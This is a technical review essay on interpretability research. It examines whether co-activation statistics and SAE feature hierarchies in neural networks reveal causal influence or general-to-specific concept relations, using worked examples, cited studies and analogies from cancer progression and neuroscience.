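In 2023, Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues, in *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, turned the same kind of graph into a full tree. They first gave each node a vector that summarised its place in the graph, using two standard methods, and then applied agglomerative clustering to the vectors. To name the clusters, they used WordNet, a database that records which English concepts are kinds of others. The match between a cluster and a WordNet category was

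F = 2 × (members they share) / (cluster size + category size)

If a cluster has eight classes, six of them dogs, and the dog category has ten classes, F is 2 × 6 / (8 + 10), or 0.67. The researchers chose the best overall assignment of categories to clusters and deleted the clusters that received no name.

The finished taxonomy orders output classes. It might place "German shepherd" under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal", where "dog" is a WordNet label for a group of classes. The hidden units influence the taxonomy through their links in the graph, but they do not appear in it. The taxonomy is therefore relevant only if a hierarchy is read as kinds of concept, and then only for the classes that people chose when they labelled the images.

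Horta and colleagues scored each taxonomy by how well its links matched WordNet's, with 1 as a perfect match. The direct score counts only immediate links, so "German shepherd" under "dog" is an error, because WordNet has "shepherd dog" in between. The transitive score accepts it. They tested networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. VGG and ResNet are standard designs for image classifiers, and the hierarchy-aware versions had extra branches that learned broader groups of classes during training. These are the best scores for each network:

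| Network | CIFAR-100, direct | CIFAR-100, transitive | ImageNet, direct | ImageNet, transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained VGG | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Trained VGG | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| ResNet | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Hierarchy-aware ResNet | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The most useful comparison is the untrained network, which reached roughly half of the trained VGG's direct score with random weights. Some of that may come from the naming step, which fits WordNet's categories to the clusters before scoring them against WordNet. The transitive score on ImageNet is better evidence of learning, since it rose from 0.03 to 0.41 with training.

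The hierarchy-aware networks scored highest, but their lead is small. The statistical tests supporting it compare scores from different clustering settings, which is weaker evidence than comparing scores from several training runs of each network. The study did not intervene on the networks, so a high score shows only that a network's activity is similar for classes that are close together in WordNet.

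Weil, Horta and colleagues (2025) extended the co-activation graph to transformers that classify text, including BERT, in *Adapting Graph-Based Analysis for Knowledge Extraction from Transformer Models*. The nodes are hidden units in each layer, but they again analyse clusters of classes rather than clusters of units. The more similar two classes were in the graph, the more often the model confused them. They found this by comparing recorded activations with the model's errors, without changing any unit. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, also from 2025, applies the graph to networks that choose actions.

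Newer work often builds a separate graph for each layer. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) correlates 4,096 units over 1,000 samples and keeps each unit's 20 strongest links, including negative ones, which gives 6 to 87 communities per layer. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) correlates neurons across the tokens of a single input and warns that the result is not "a literal wiring diagram". Neither paper uses interventions to build its graph.

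### Clusters of SAE features

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) clustered the roughly 16,000 features of an SAE from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted two features as occurring together if both were active somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. Features can therefore be in the same cluster without being active on the same token, if they appear in the same kinds of text. Wide blocks also raise base rates. A feature active on a random 1% of tokens would appear in about 92% of blocks.

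They compared five measures of association. Applying them to the earlier 10,000-token example shows how much the choice matters. Units A and B have a real association, while B and the dense unit D overlap only as much as chance predicts. The last column is for two unrelated units that are each active on 100 tokens and are active together on one.

| Measure | A and B | D and B | Two rare units |
|---|---|---|---|
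| Jaccard: shared tokens / tokens with either unit | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Dice: 2 × shared tokens / sum of the two counts | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Overlap: shared tokens / smaller count | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Simple matching: share of tokens on which both are active or both inactive | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Phi | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |

Overlap equals coverage of the rarer unit, so it has the same problem with dense units. Simple matching scores the two unrelated rare units highest because both are nearly always inactive. Only phi gives zero for both unrelated pairs.

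Two 2026 studies handle base rates in other ways. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) counts a head as active when its largest attention weight is above that head's own median, so every head has a base rate of one half. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) counts how often two neurons both matter to a prediction, and measures how far that count exceeds the one expected from their individual frequencies. Both studies then ablate the groups they find, since units that fire together can have different effects.

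Li and colleagues used spectral clustering, which divides the features into a number of groups that the researcher chooses in advance. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group mostly split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers. Spectral clustering makes each division separately, so the smaller groups need not fit inside the larger ones as they would in a tree, whereas agglomerative clustering guarantees this nesting.

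Li and colleagues tested whether features that occur together have more similar directions in the SAE's decoder than chance would predict. They clustered the features a second time, by direction alone, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's co-occurrence group from its direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions.

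The match is clearly not due to chance, but with thousands of features even a modest match can be many standard deviations from chance. The test also concerns the features' directions, and the study did not intervene on the features to find out what they do. No intervention could have revealed causal edges within the clusters, because features of the same SAE cannot influence each other. If the correlated features came from adjacent layers, one could influence the other.

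## What can activation statistics alone reveal about causal direction?

Correlation is symmetric, so a tree built from correlations has no arrows to test. Activation coverage does produce arrows, but their direction depends only on which unit is active more often, so an arrow from A down to B doesn't show that A drives B.

### Where the arrow comes from

The two coverages of a pair share a numerator, so for any units that are sometimes active together, dividing one by the other leaves only the base rates:

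P(A | B) / P(B | A) = P(A) / P(B)

Coverage can be asymmetric even if the units are unrelated. Randomly shuffling B's column of the activity table destroys any relation between the two units. In the earlier example with 1,000 and 100 active tokens, the shuffle lowers coverage of B by A from 0.95 to about 0.10, so the link disappears. Yet coverage of B by A is still ten times coverage of A by B.

A more sophisticated statistic for pairs would have the same limit. Two columns of ones and zeros give only four counts: tokens with both units active, with only A, with only B, and with neither. Exchanging the units' names swaps the "only A" and "only B" counts and leaves the other two unchanged. In the example, the "only A" and "only B" counts are 905 and 5, and their difference, 900, equals the difference between the units' totals. If the two units were active equally often, these two counts would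 be equal, and every statistic computed from the table would have the same value in both directions.

The inferred direction can change even when the network stays the same. If we count A as active only above half of its maximum, it is active on 80 tokens, 70 of them shared with B. Coverage of B by A is now 0.70 and coverage of A by B is 0.875, so B becomes the parent. A causal edge can't depend on a threshold that the researcher chose after the forward pass.

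Base rates could still indicate causal direction if there were a separate reason to expect causes to be active more often than their effects, as there is in cancer research.

### Why the same statistic works for tumours

A tumour collects mutations over years, but a biopsy usually records only which mutations are present on one day. Many biopsies together give a table of the same form as an activity table, with a row for each sample, a column for each mutation, and a one wherever the sample has the mutation. *Inferring tree causal models of cancer progression with probability raising* (Olde Loohuis, Caravagna and colleagues, 2013) uses such a table to reconstruct the order in which mutations occur.

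They start from a definition by the philosopher Patrick Suppes. An event c is a *prima facie* cause of an event e, meaning a cause at first sight, if c happens before e and

P(e | c) > P(e | not c)

The inequality is called *probability raising*. It holds in both directions or in neither, because it is equivalent to a lift above 1, but the size of the increase differs between directions. In the 10,000-token example, B is active on 9.5% of A's tokens and 0.056% of other tokens, so A raises B's probability by a factor of 171. B raises A's probability from 9.1% to 95%, a factor of 10.4.

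That looks like strong evidence that A comes first. However, Olde Loohuis and colleagues prove that whenever two events raise each other's probability, the more frequent one always has the larger factor. A little algebra shows why: the factor for A minus the factor for B has the same sign as

[P(A) − P(B)] × [P(A, B) − P(A)P(B)]

where P(A, B) is the share of tokens on which both units are active. Probability raising makes the second bracket positive, so the first bracket decides. The comparison of 171 with 10.4 therefore repeats the comparison of base rates.

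This is useful for tumours because mutations persist. A sample with a late mutation normally still has the earlier ones that led to it, while other samples have the early mutations but not yet the late one. *CAPRI* (2014), which describes a related method, explicitly assumes that genomic changes found in more samples probably happened earlier, because such changes accumulate. Researchers can therefore use frequency to infer the order of mutations when they don't know the dates.

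Olde Loohuis and colleagues prove that their method recovers the correct tree, or set of separate trees, from unlimited samples if the data come from such a structure and each mutation follows a single parent. The proof still holds with some noise. If the rarest mutation occurs in 5% of samples, up to about 30% of the table's entries can be replaced by random values.

They also tested the method on 100 artificial trees with 20 mutations each. With 50 noise-free samples, the reconstructed tree was on average about 6 edits away from the true one, compared with about 13 for an older method based on correlation and frequency. With 250 samples, the figures were close to 0 and about 6. The artificial data came from the kind of tree the method assumes, so these tests show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not that real tumours satisfy them.

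The method makes the strong assumptions that every mutation has at most one cause and that the table includes all the relevant mutations. *Cancer progression models and fitness landscapes* explains that methods of this type also treat each tumour as a separate run of one process with the same constraints. Even with these assumptions, Olde Loohuis and colleagues aim to recover the order of events rather than "causalities *per se*". They warn that a late event with several possible causes can be frequent, which would mislead the method.

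Hidden units do not satisfy the main assumption. A unit's activity on one token does not carry over to the next, and each row of an activity table records a finished forward pass instead of a process still under way. A unit resembles a late mutation in one situation, when it can be active only if one particular earlier unit is. The cause is then at least as common as the effect. But if a unit is active whenever *any* of several earlier units is, the effect is at least as common as each of its causes, so treating the more common unit as the cause gets the direction wrong.

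### Common causes and equivalent graphs

Adding a third unit gives a researcher more to work with, because it becomes possible to ask whether two units are still related once the third is taken into account. Suppose units X, Y and Z are each active on 400 of 800 tokens, with these counts:

| | Z active | Z inactive |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y both active | 225 | 75 |
| Only X active | 25 | 75 |
| Only Y active | 75 | 25 |
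| Neither active | 75 | 225 |

X and Z are related, since Z is active on 250 of the 400 tokens where X is active, or 62.5%, against a base rate of 50%. But Z is active on three quarters of the tokens where Y is active and one quarter of those where Y is inactive, whether or not X is active. X and Z are therefore independent given Y.

At least three causal graphs can produce this table exactly:

- X influences Y, and Y influences Z.
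- Z influences Y, and Y influences X.
- Y influences both X and Z, which have no influence on each other.

The graphs X → Y → Z, Z → Y → X and X ← Y → Z are *Markov equivalent*, meaning that they imply the same independencies. More tokens would make the counts more precise without favouring any of the three graphs, and base rates can't help here because they are all equal. Interventions can tell the graphs apart. Ablating X changes Z only in the first graph, and ablating Z changes X only in the second. In the third, Y is a common cause, so ablating X or Z doesn't change the other.

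A fourth arrangement, in which X and Z both influence Y, produces a different pattern. Suppose X and Z are independent, each active on half of all tokens, and Y is active if at least one of them is. Among the tokens where Y is active, X must be active wherever Z is not, so the two are negatively related there. This arrangement is called a collider, and methods for inferring causal graphs use its pattern as one of their main clues for orienting arrows. The same effect can mislead anyone who selects tokens by one unit's activity and then measures how two other units are related, because the selection itself can create the relation.

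All of this assumes that the third unit is in the table. Huang (2015), in *Effects of hidden nodes on network structure inference*, works out what happens when it is not. In the simplest case, two recorded neurons have no connection to each other, and both connect with equal strength to a neuron that nobody records. Huang estimates the connection between the recorded pair from their correlation. If the hidden neuron has no bias towards firing or staying silent, the estimate is

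J(estimated) = t² / (1 − t⁴), where t = tanh(J)

and J is the strength of each connection to the hidden neuron. The true value is zero. For J = 0.2 the estimate is 0.04, which a researcher might well ignore, but for J = 1 it is 0.87. In simulations of networks with 100 neurons, errors in the estimated connections grew as Huang hid more of them.

Huang also considers two recorded neurons joined through a chain of hidden ones. The method again infers a direct connection, and its estimated strength falls as the chain gets longer. Here influence does pass between the two neurons, but only through the hidden ones, so there is no direct connection for a researcher to remove.

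Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, but a co-activation hierarchy often covers only a single layer, or only the SAE features they could interpret. Any cause outside that selection is a hidden variable in the analysis.

In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) describe a system by a *structural causal model*, a list of equations that each compute one variable from its direct causes and from factors outside the system. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value. Xia and colleagues prove that a neural network trained to reproduce everything observable about such a system can still be wrong about interventions, however expressive the network is. In some systems, matching the observations is enough to settle the effects of every intervention, but these have probability zero under a standard way of measuring the set of possible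 systems.

Going further requires assumptions about which variables can influence which. Researchers who study trained networks are unusually well placed because they have the weights, and therefore all the equations. The theorem applies when they ignore the equations and use only the activity table.

### Influence that leaves no correlation

Inferring causes from observational data usually requires a second assumption, called *faithfulness*, which holds that any independence between variables in the data results from the structure of the causal graph rather than a coincidence in the strengths of the links. Without this assumption, finding no correlation between two variables is not evidence that neither influences the other.

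Faithfulness fails when two routes cancel. Suppose that unit Y copies unit X, and a later unit computes

Z = ReLU(T + X − Y)

where T is some unrelated cue. X pushes Z up directly and pulls it down by the same amount through Y. In the recordings, Z follows T and has no relation to X. Ablate Y alone, however, and Z rises on every token on which X is active. Elhage and colleagues' hints that some components remove what earlier layers wrote make this more than a curiosity for transformers, although exact cancellation is presumably rarer than partial cancellation. Partial cancellation leaves a weak correlation, which a cut-off would discard anyway.

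Pairwise activation statistics can also miss the causes of a unit that responds to a combination of others. Let X and Y be independent, each active on half of the tokens, and let Z be active when exactly one of them is. Z is active on half of X's tokens and on half of the rest, so X and Z have a lift of 1 and a correlation of 0, as do Y and Z. But switching X on or off always changes whether Z is active. No method that scores co-activation two units at a time would link any of these three.

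### What the architecture settles

A feedforward network is one in which every layer receives input only from earlier layers. Its design answers some causal questions without any recordings.

Two units in the same layer cannot influence each other during one forward pass. All the neurons of an MLP read the residual stream before any of them has written to it, and the heads of one attention layer work in parallel. So if neurons in one layer form a co-activation hierarchy, none of the links between them is a causal edge. When a language model generates text, a unit can affect its neighbours indirectly, because the token it helps to produce becomes input for the next pass.

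Between layers, influence can only go from the earlier layer to the later one, so the activity table isn't needed to find the direction. A coverage arrow that disagrees with the layer order cannot be right as a causal claim. If A is the parent of B but sits in a later layer, any influence between them must run from B, the child, to A. If A sits in the earlier layer, the arrow matches the only possible direction, but that is not evidence that the link exists, because B may not be sensitive to A's output.

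Conditional independence is supposed to help answer the remaining question of whether there is a link. It works less well on trained networks than on the systems statisticians developed it for, because a trained network normally has no randomness of its own, so the text determines every unit's activity. Apart from small numerical variations in some implementations, which are not much use for inference, all the variation in the table comes from differences between texts. The input is therefore a common cause of every unit in the network.

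The usual way to control for a common cause is to compare cases in which it has the same value. Here that would mean comparing tokens with identical preceding text. But each unit has the same activation on all such tokens, so there is no variation to compare. An intervention avoids this problem by changing one unit while the text stays the same.

Exact dependence between units also makes causal links hard to identify. Suppose X is active on 100 tokens, Y copies it one layer later, and Z, in the layer after that, is active on 60 of the same tokens. Z might read X directly from the residual stream, or it might read Y. We can't test whether X matters once Y is known, because X never varies while Y stays the same. The reverse test fails for the same reason. A program that runs both tests will report that Z is independent of X given Y, and also independent of Y given X. Together, these results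 would imply that Z has no direct link to either, even if it reads one of them. If Y failed to copy X on two tokens, both tests would be possible, but their results would depend on those two tokens.

Other methods try to infer causal direction from the activation values themselves. They typically assume that an effect equals some function of its cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. In a network, the only candidate for this noise is the contribution of other units. Those units respond to the same text as the cause, so there is little reason to expect their contribution to be independent of it.

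In transformers, token-level co-activation can also miss causal links because attention heads move information between token positions. For example, in "The dog slept because it was tired", an early unit is active on "dog", and an attention head carries that information to "it", where a later unit for pronouns that refer to animals is active. The two units are never active on the same token, so coverage is zero in both directions, but ablating the early unit at "dog" may silence the later one at "it".

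Counting over larger stretches of text, as Li and colleagues did with their blocks of 256 tokens, would find this pair, but also many pairs that share only a topic. Counting how often B is active a few tokens after A would be more selective. In a language model that reads from left to right, information can't flow to an earlier position, so B's later activation can't have influenced A's earlier one. But an earlier word can still activate both units, one after the other, without either affecting the other.

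### Four networks with one activity table

A small example makes the limits concrete. The input is a single word, and the embedding supplies several cues with a value of 1 or 0. One cue marks animals, one marks anything connected with dogs, and others mark the individual words "dog", "cat" and "horse". In 10,000 tokens, units A and B behave as follows:

| Word | Tokens | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
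| dog | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| cat | 200 | 1 | 0 |
| horse | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| kennel | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| all others | 9,550 | 0 | 0 |

A is active whenever B is, and B is active on a quarter of the tokens where A is active. Every method from the earlier sections that produces a direction would put A above B.

In the *same-layer* network, both units read the embedding. A copies the animal cue and B copies the cue for the word "dog":

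A = animal, B = dog

In the *gating* network, A copies the animal cue in the first layer. B, in the second layer, combines A with the cue for anything connected with dogs:

A = animal, B = ReLU(A + dog-related − 1)

On "dog", A and the dog-related cue are both 1, so B is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. B is 0 on "cat", where the cue is missing, and on "kennel", where A is inactive.

The *pooling* network works the other way round. Its first layer has separate units for dogs, cats and horses, and B is the unit for dogs. A, in the second layer, adds them up:

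B = dog, A = B + cat unit + horse unit

At most one of the three is active on any word, so A is 1 on every animal and 0 elsewhere. In effect, A is an OR over B and its siblings.

The *no-link* network has A in the first layer and B in the second, but B reads the "dog" cue straight from the embedding, which the residual stream still carries, and gives A's output a weight of zero:

A = animal, B = dog (one layer later)

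All four networks produce the table above, value for value. Coverage, lift, phi and masked cosine similarity are therefore identical in all of them. So is any other quantity that one could compute from the two columns. Ablation gives different answers:

| Network | B on "dog" after ablating A | A on "dog" after ablating B | A on "cat" after ablating B | Actual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-layer | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
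| Gating | 0 | 1 | 1 | Parent to child |
| Pooling | 1 | 0 | 1 | Child to parent |
| No-link | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |

The coverage arrow matches the direction of influence in one of the four networks. In the pooling network it is backwards, so switching off the parent, A, would not silence the dog unit, B. Ablating B removes A's response to "dog" but not to "cat" or "horse", so averaging over all of A's tokens would make the effect look a quarter of its size on "dog".

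The results of activation tests also depend on the input. In the gating network, forcing A to 1 switches B on when the input is "kennel", because the dog-related cue is already there, but not when the input is "chair". A researcher who tried only "chair" might conclude that A has no effect on B.

Even the sign of an influence can be invisible. Take the no-link network and let B compute

B = ReLU(2 × dog − A)

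B's activation is 2 − 1 = 1 on "dog" and 0 on every other word, so the activity table has not changed. But A now suppresses B, even though it has perfect coverage of B, and ablating A raises B from 1 to 2.

Recording more units would not distinguish the networks. The pooling network has cat and horse units, but the same-layer network could also contain cat and horse units that have no outgoing connections. Any additional column that one network produces can be added to the others in this way, without connecting it to A or B. Estimators that condition on many units at once cannot distinguish the networks either, because they must return identical answers when given identical tables.

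Knowing the units' layers does narrow the options. If the more common unit comes first, as in the gating and no-link networks, pooling is impossible, but that unit might be a precondition for the later one. If it comes second, gating is impossible, but it might be collecting the outputs of several earlier units. Base rates and layer order can therefore suggest which kind of link to look for, but they can't establish that a link exists. Finding out how often trained models resemble each of these small networks requires intervention experiments.

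### Recurrent circuits with known wiring

Base rates and correlations would be more useful in a network whose design does not fix the direction of influence. In a recurrent network, units feed back into one another over time, so either unit in a pair could influence the other. Neuroscientists face this problem in living brains. Tracing the wiring is slow and expensive, so they have long tried to infer connections from recordings. In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, Das and Fiete (2020) tested how well this works by simulating circuits with known wiring and comparing that wiring with the inferred connections.

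Their neurons formed a ring, and every neuron had the same pattern of connections to the others, shaped like a Mexican hat in cross-section. One number scaled the strength of all the connections. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) describes how changing this number moved the circuit from a weak regime, typical of sensory processing, through an intermediate one that amplifies its input, to a strong one typical of memory. The wiring diagram stayed the same, so differences in the errors had to come from the strength of the connections.

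The methods Das and Fiete tested go beyond pairwise correlation by trying to *explain away* correlations. If two neurons fire together because a third drives both, a good method should attribute the correlation to the third neuron and report no link between the pair. They found that the methods were still biased towards reporting connections between strongly correlated but unconnected neurons, even with unlimited data and every neuron recorded.

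The error occurs when the neurons are strongly correlated and the statistical model used for inference also differs from how the circuit works. The need for strong correlation explains why the error is worst in the circuits with strong connections. Das and Fiete regard some difference between model and circuit as inevitable outside simulations. A slightly wrong model does little harm when correlations are weak, but when neurons are almost always active together, a small mistake in how the model accounts for one neuron's activity can appear as a connection from another.

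Yoon (2025), in *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses*, gives an idea of the size of these errors in a similar ring of 100 neurons. The settings produced several bumps of activity at once around the ring, so neurons in different bumps fired together without being connected. Yoon simulated eight minutes of activity and applied four methods. After aligning and rescaling the estimated connections, Yoon measured their distance from the true ones, with 0 as a perfect result:

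| Method | Neurons fire at a fixed threshold | Neurons fire with some randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network (Yoon's method) | 0.061 | 0.049 |
| Generalized linear model | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| Tensor component analysis | 0.762 | 0.761 |
| Sequential matrix factorization | 0.789 | 0.796 |

A generalized linear model predicts each neuron's next spikes from the recent spikes of all the others, and researchers read the fitted weights as connections. The last two methods group neurons with similar activity, and inferring wiring from correlations within those groups did much worse. All three established methods inferred links between neurons with weak connections or none.

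Yoon's method reduced the error to a quarter of the linear model's or less, so estimates from recordings need not be as biased as the linear model's. But this improvement reveals little about direction, because the method assumes that the connections between two neurons are equally strong both ways. That assumption suits the ring, but the method could not have discovered a one-way link.

Transformers have no loops within a forward pass, so activity cannot settle into self-sustaining bumps and create correlations that way. The two conditions behind the error are still common in transformers. Units that respond to related words can be strongly correlated, and a linear model of how one layer affects another omits the ReLU steps and attention in between. If the bias comes from using the wrong model, collecting activity on a billion more tokens would not correct it.

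As a remedy, Das and Fiete suggest applying a simple suppressive input that pushes the circuit far from its usual state, then recording the activity that follows. With enough of these recordings, they expect that even plain correlations could give better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to undisturbed activity. The suppressive input is an intervention, though cruder than ablating neurons one by one.

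## Do nested activations mark a general feature and its special cases?

On the conceptual reading of a hierarchy, a parent stands for something general and its children for special cases of it. This could be true even if no unit in the hierarchy affects any other. Many studies adopt this reading from the start. *From Atoms to Trees* (2026), for instance, presents a feature for science, technology and research with a narrower feature for scientific disciplines below it. The narrower feature has two children, one for the names of disciplines such as biology and physics, and one for the words "science" and "scientists". The paper describes the result as a clear conceptual taxonomy. The discipline names fit, but "science" is the general term for the disciplines, so it is odd to make it a child of the disciplines feature.

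Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) designed an SAE in which a "corgi" feature can be active only if a "dog" feature is. They report that building in a semantic hierarchy improves both reconstruction and interpretability. Those gains are a good reason to use the design, but they are averages over a whole SAE. A particular child feature could still have nothing to do with its parent, and one has to examine the pair to find out.

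### Perfect coverage between unrelated features

Cao and colleagues examined a dense feature that is active on about 20% of tokens and has no discernible meaning. It covers many other features perfectly, so a hierarchy built from coverage would show it as their common generalisation.

Their time feature has a clear meaning, and it covers a feature for political parties only because it is weakly active on political words. Limiting the parent's base rate would not reliably exclude this link, because the time feature is not dense. A higher activity threshold would remove the link, but it might also remove weak activations on words that are about time.

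The problem also occurs in Matryoshka SAEs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced this design, which trains several nested dictionaries at once, partly to stop general features from going missing. In one of these SAEs, Cao and colleagues examined a parent with two children, each with a coverage of about 0.98. One child shared the parent's meaning, but the other represented a different concept and overlapped with the parent only through low, spurious activation values.

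### The reconstruction score

To coverage, Cao and colleagues add a second condition, that the parent's direction should help to rebuild the model's representation of the child's concept. Their reconstruction score is

S = min(d\*·d_child, d\*·d_parent)

d_child and d_parent are the two features' decoder directions, the vectors that the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the features are active. d\* is the direction that represents the child's concept in the model's own activations. All three have length 1, so each product is a cosine, which is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Because the score uses the smaller cosine, a pair scores well only if both features point partly towards the concept.

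Since d\* is unknown, Cao and colleagues estimate it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the model's activations to predict whether the child's concept is present. They train the probe with the child feature's activity as the training signal, then use the probe's weights, scaled to length 1, as d\*.

Suppose a model represents "dog" as 0.6 times an animal direction plus 0.8 times a perpendicular, dog-specific direction. If the SAE has a feature for each direction, the score is min(0.8, 0.6) = 0.6. For the political feature and the time feature, the products might be 0.95 and 0.05, for a score of 0.05. No realistic pair scores close to 1, because the two decoder directions would have to be nearly identical. Among pairs with perfect coverage, the average overlap between the two directions was 0.04 in one of Cao and colleagues' own SAEs and 0.06 in a standard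 one. For perpendicular directions, the highest score is about 0.71, when d\* lies halfway between them.

It would be cheaper to use the child's encoder weights as d\*, since the SAE already contains them. Cao and colleagues argue that this cannot work. The parent already accounts for the part of the activation vector that lies along its own direction, so training pushes the child's encoder to discount that part. In their approximation,

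e_child ≈ d_child − k d_parent, where k = d_child·d_parent

Multiplying both sides by d_parent gives k − k = 0, so the child's encoder is nearly perpendicular to the parent's decoder direction whether or not the parent is sensible. A score based on the angle between them could not distinguish sensible parents from others.

The probe separates the examples. For each of ten children of the meaningless dense feature, the parent's direction correlated weakly with the probe. For a parent in a standard SAE with five closely related children, the correlation was high for all five, though slightly lower for the one whose context differed a little. Across 100 parents, the children with the highest coverage tended to have the highest probe correlations. Coverage is therefore informative on average, even though it fails badly for some pairs.

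The reconstruction score can also favour the wrong parent. For a feature that represents "Monday", the time feature's direction was only the third closest to the probe. The second closest belonged to a feature that is active on "Mon" and "Poly" and seems to represent numerical prefixes. The score alone would make "Monday" a special case of a numerical prefix. Cao and colleagues therefore require both coverage, to ensure that the parent is general enough, and reconstruction, to ensure that it is specific enough to be related.

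A probe will use any cue that helps it recognise the child's tokens, which in this example included spelling. Similarly, a feature for veterinary articles might score well as a parent of a dog feature because such articles mention dogs, even though a dog is not a kind of article. The score is better at rejecting unrelated pairs than at distinguishing "is a kind of" from other associations. The child's mistakes also affect the score, because the probe learns from the child's activity.

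### Which SAEs have more of these pairs?

Cao and colleagues used the two conditions to compare their Tree SAE, which lets a child be active only if its assigned parent is, with three other designs: a standard SAE that keeps a fixed number of features active, a Matryoshka SAE, and an SAE based on the matching pursuit algorithm. In the main comparison, all had about 24,000 features and read from the same layer of GPT-2 small. They sampled 100 parents from the more active half of each SAE's features and found candidate children by masked cosine similarity. For the Tree SAE, they also drew candidates from the assigned tree. A pair passed if both features' decoder directions were among the SAE's five closest to the probe.

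The Tree SAE had substantially more passing pairs than the others by either method, and its assigned tree did slightly better than masked cosine similarity. The test is demanding, because an arbitrary parent would almost never rank in the top five of 24,000. But the comparison favors the Tree SAE, whose training rewards parents for reconstructing activations without their children's help. Some of its assigned pairs still violate the reconstruction condition.

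The top-five rule also penalises large dictionaries for reasons mostly unrelated to hierarchy. Six near-identical dog features in an SAE could push a good animal feature out of the top five.

Siblings in a Tree SAE were active together less than 3% of the time. This is some evidence that they represent different special cases, but an SAE that allows only a few of its narrower features to be active on each token will rarely activate two siblings together anyway.

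### The set-inclusion study

Zhang and colleagues tested the conceptual reading on a much larger collection of features, using written descriptions instead of decoder directions. They took the 168,964 entries in Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space. They put each entry in a prompt after two example lines about first letters, such as one giving T as the first letter of "tartan". They recorded the residual stream after layer 12 at the entry's token and ran it through 36 SAEs, which covered two designs, three dictionary sizes and six levels of sparsity.

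They kept the 269,580 features that were active on at least 30 of the tokens set aside for building the hierarchy, but on no more than half of all tokens. They placed these features in a single hierarchy. As before, each feature's parent was the least active feature that covers at least 70% of its tokens. They then asked whether the child was a kind of its parent, as Reuters is a kind of news organisation, which would make the parent what linguists call a *hypernym*.

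The test has three steps:

1. The language model Claude Haiku 5.5 sees 30 tokens on which a feature is active and 30 on which it isn't, and writes a rule of at most 20 words. The two sets match in length, frequency and the share of English words, so these properties don't give the answer away.
2. In a separate query, the language model sees only the rule and picks out the tokens that fit it from a new sample. This happens once with the parent's rule and once with the child's.
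3. The pair passes if the parent's rule fits the child's tokens and the child's rule does not fit the parent's other tokens.

Checking both directions matters because two features with the same meaning would pass the first half of step 3 and fail the second. These are the results, with the average share of tokens that fit each rule:

| Parent's base rate | Pairs tested | Parent's rule, child's tokens | Parent's rule, parent's other tokens | Child's rule, child's tokens | Child's rule, parent's other tokens | Pairs that passed |
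|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 40 | 81% | 35% | 89% | 22% | 70% |
| 1–10% | 37 | 54% | 31% | 65% | 21% | 32% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 23% | 17% | 33% | 3% | 3% |

The hierarchy contains 269,580 features, but the pass rates are based on only 114 pairs. For the most specific parents, 28 of 40 pairs passed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 82%. The intervals for the other two groups are about 20% to 49% and 0.5% to 14%. None of the intervals overlap, so the decline in pass rate is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact percentages are imprecise.

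As a control, Zhang and colleagues replaced each parent with another feature of the same size. No control pair passed, and the substitutes' rules fitted only 1–5% of the children's tokens. Size alone therefore can't explain a specific parent's success. However, this is a fairly weak control, because a random feature active on under 1% of tokens will seldom be related to the child. A stronger control would use features that cover, say, half of the child's tokens, just short of the cut-off.

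Most links don't look like the successful ones, because 87% of children have a wide parent. At these pass rates, only about 37% of all links would be hypernym pairs, even if every wide parent belonged to the middle group. The share would be much lower if most wide parents are active on more than a tenth of tokens.

### How much depends on the descriptions

A pair can fail the test because the child isn't a kind of its parent, or because the language model couldn't describe one of them. The table suggests that the second problem is common. For parents active on over 10% of tokens, the parent's rule fitted only 17% of tokens where the parent was active without the child, compared with 10% of tokens where neither was active, so the rule hardly describes the parent. The result for these parents is therefore better evidence that they lack a concise description than that their meaning is unrelated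 to the child's.

The figures for specific parents also need some caution. The rules for these parents fitted 81% of the child's tokens but only 35% of the parent's other tokens. If a parent represents news media in general, its rule should fit the names of other news organisations about as well as it fits "Reuters". The test does not require this, so a pair could pass even if the parent's rule describes little beyond the child.

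Zhang and colleagues' other results give further reasons not to trust labels without testing them. The language model generated a rule for 79% of randomly chosen features, but only 26% had a rule that worked on new tokens, meaning that its accuracy averaged at least 75% across tokens inside and outside the feature. For pairs of features that were often active together, Zhang and colleagues also asked the language model whether the overlap captured what the two had in common. The answer was yes for 38% of the overlaps that had an accurate rule and for 37% of the rest, so it did not help predict which overlaps had one.

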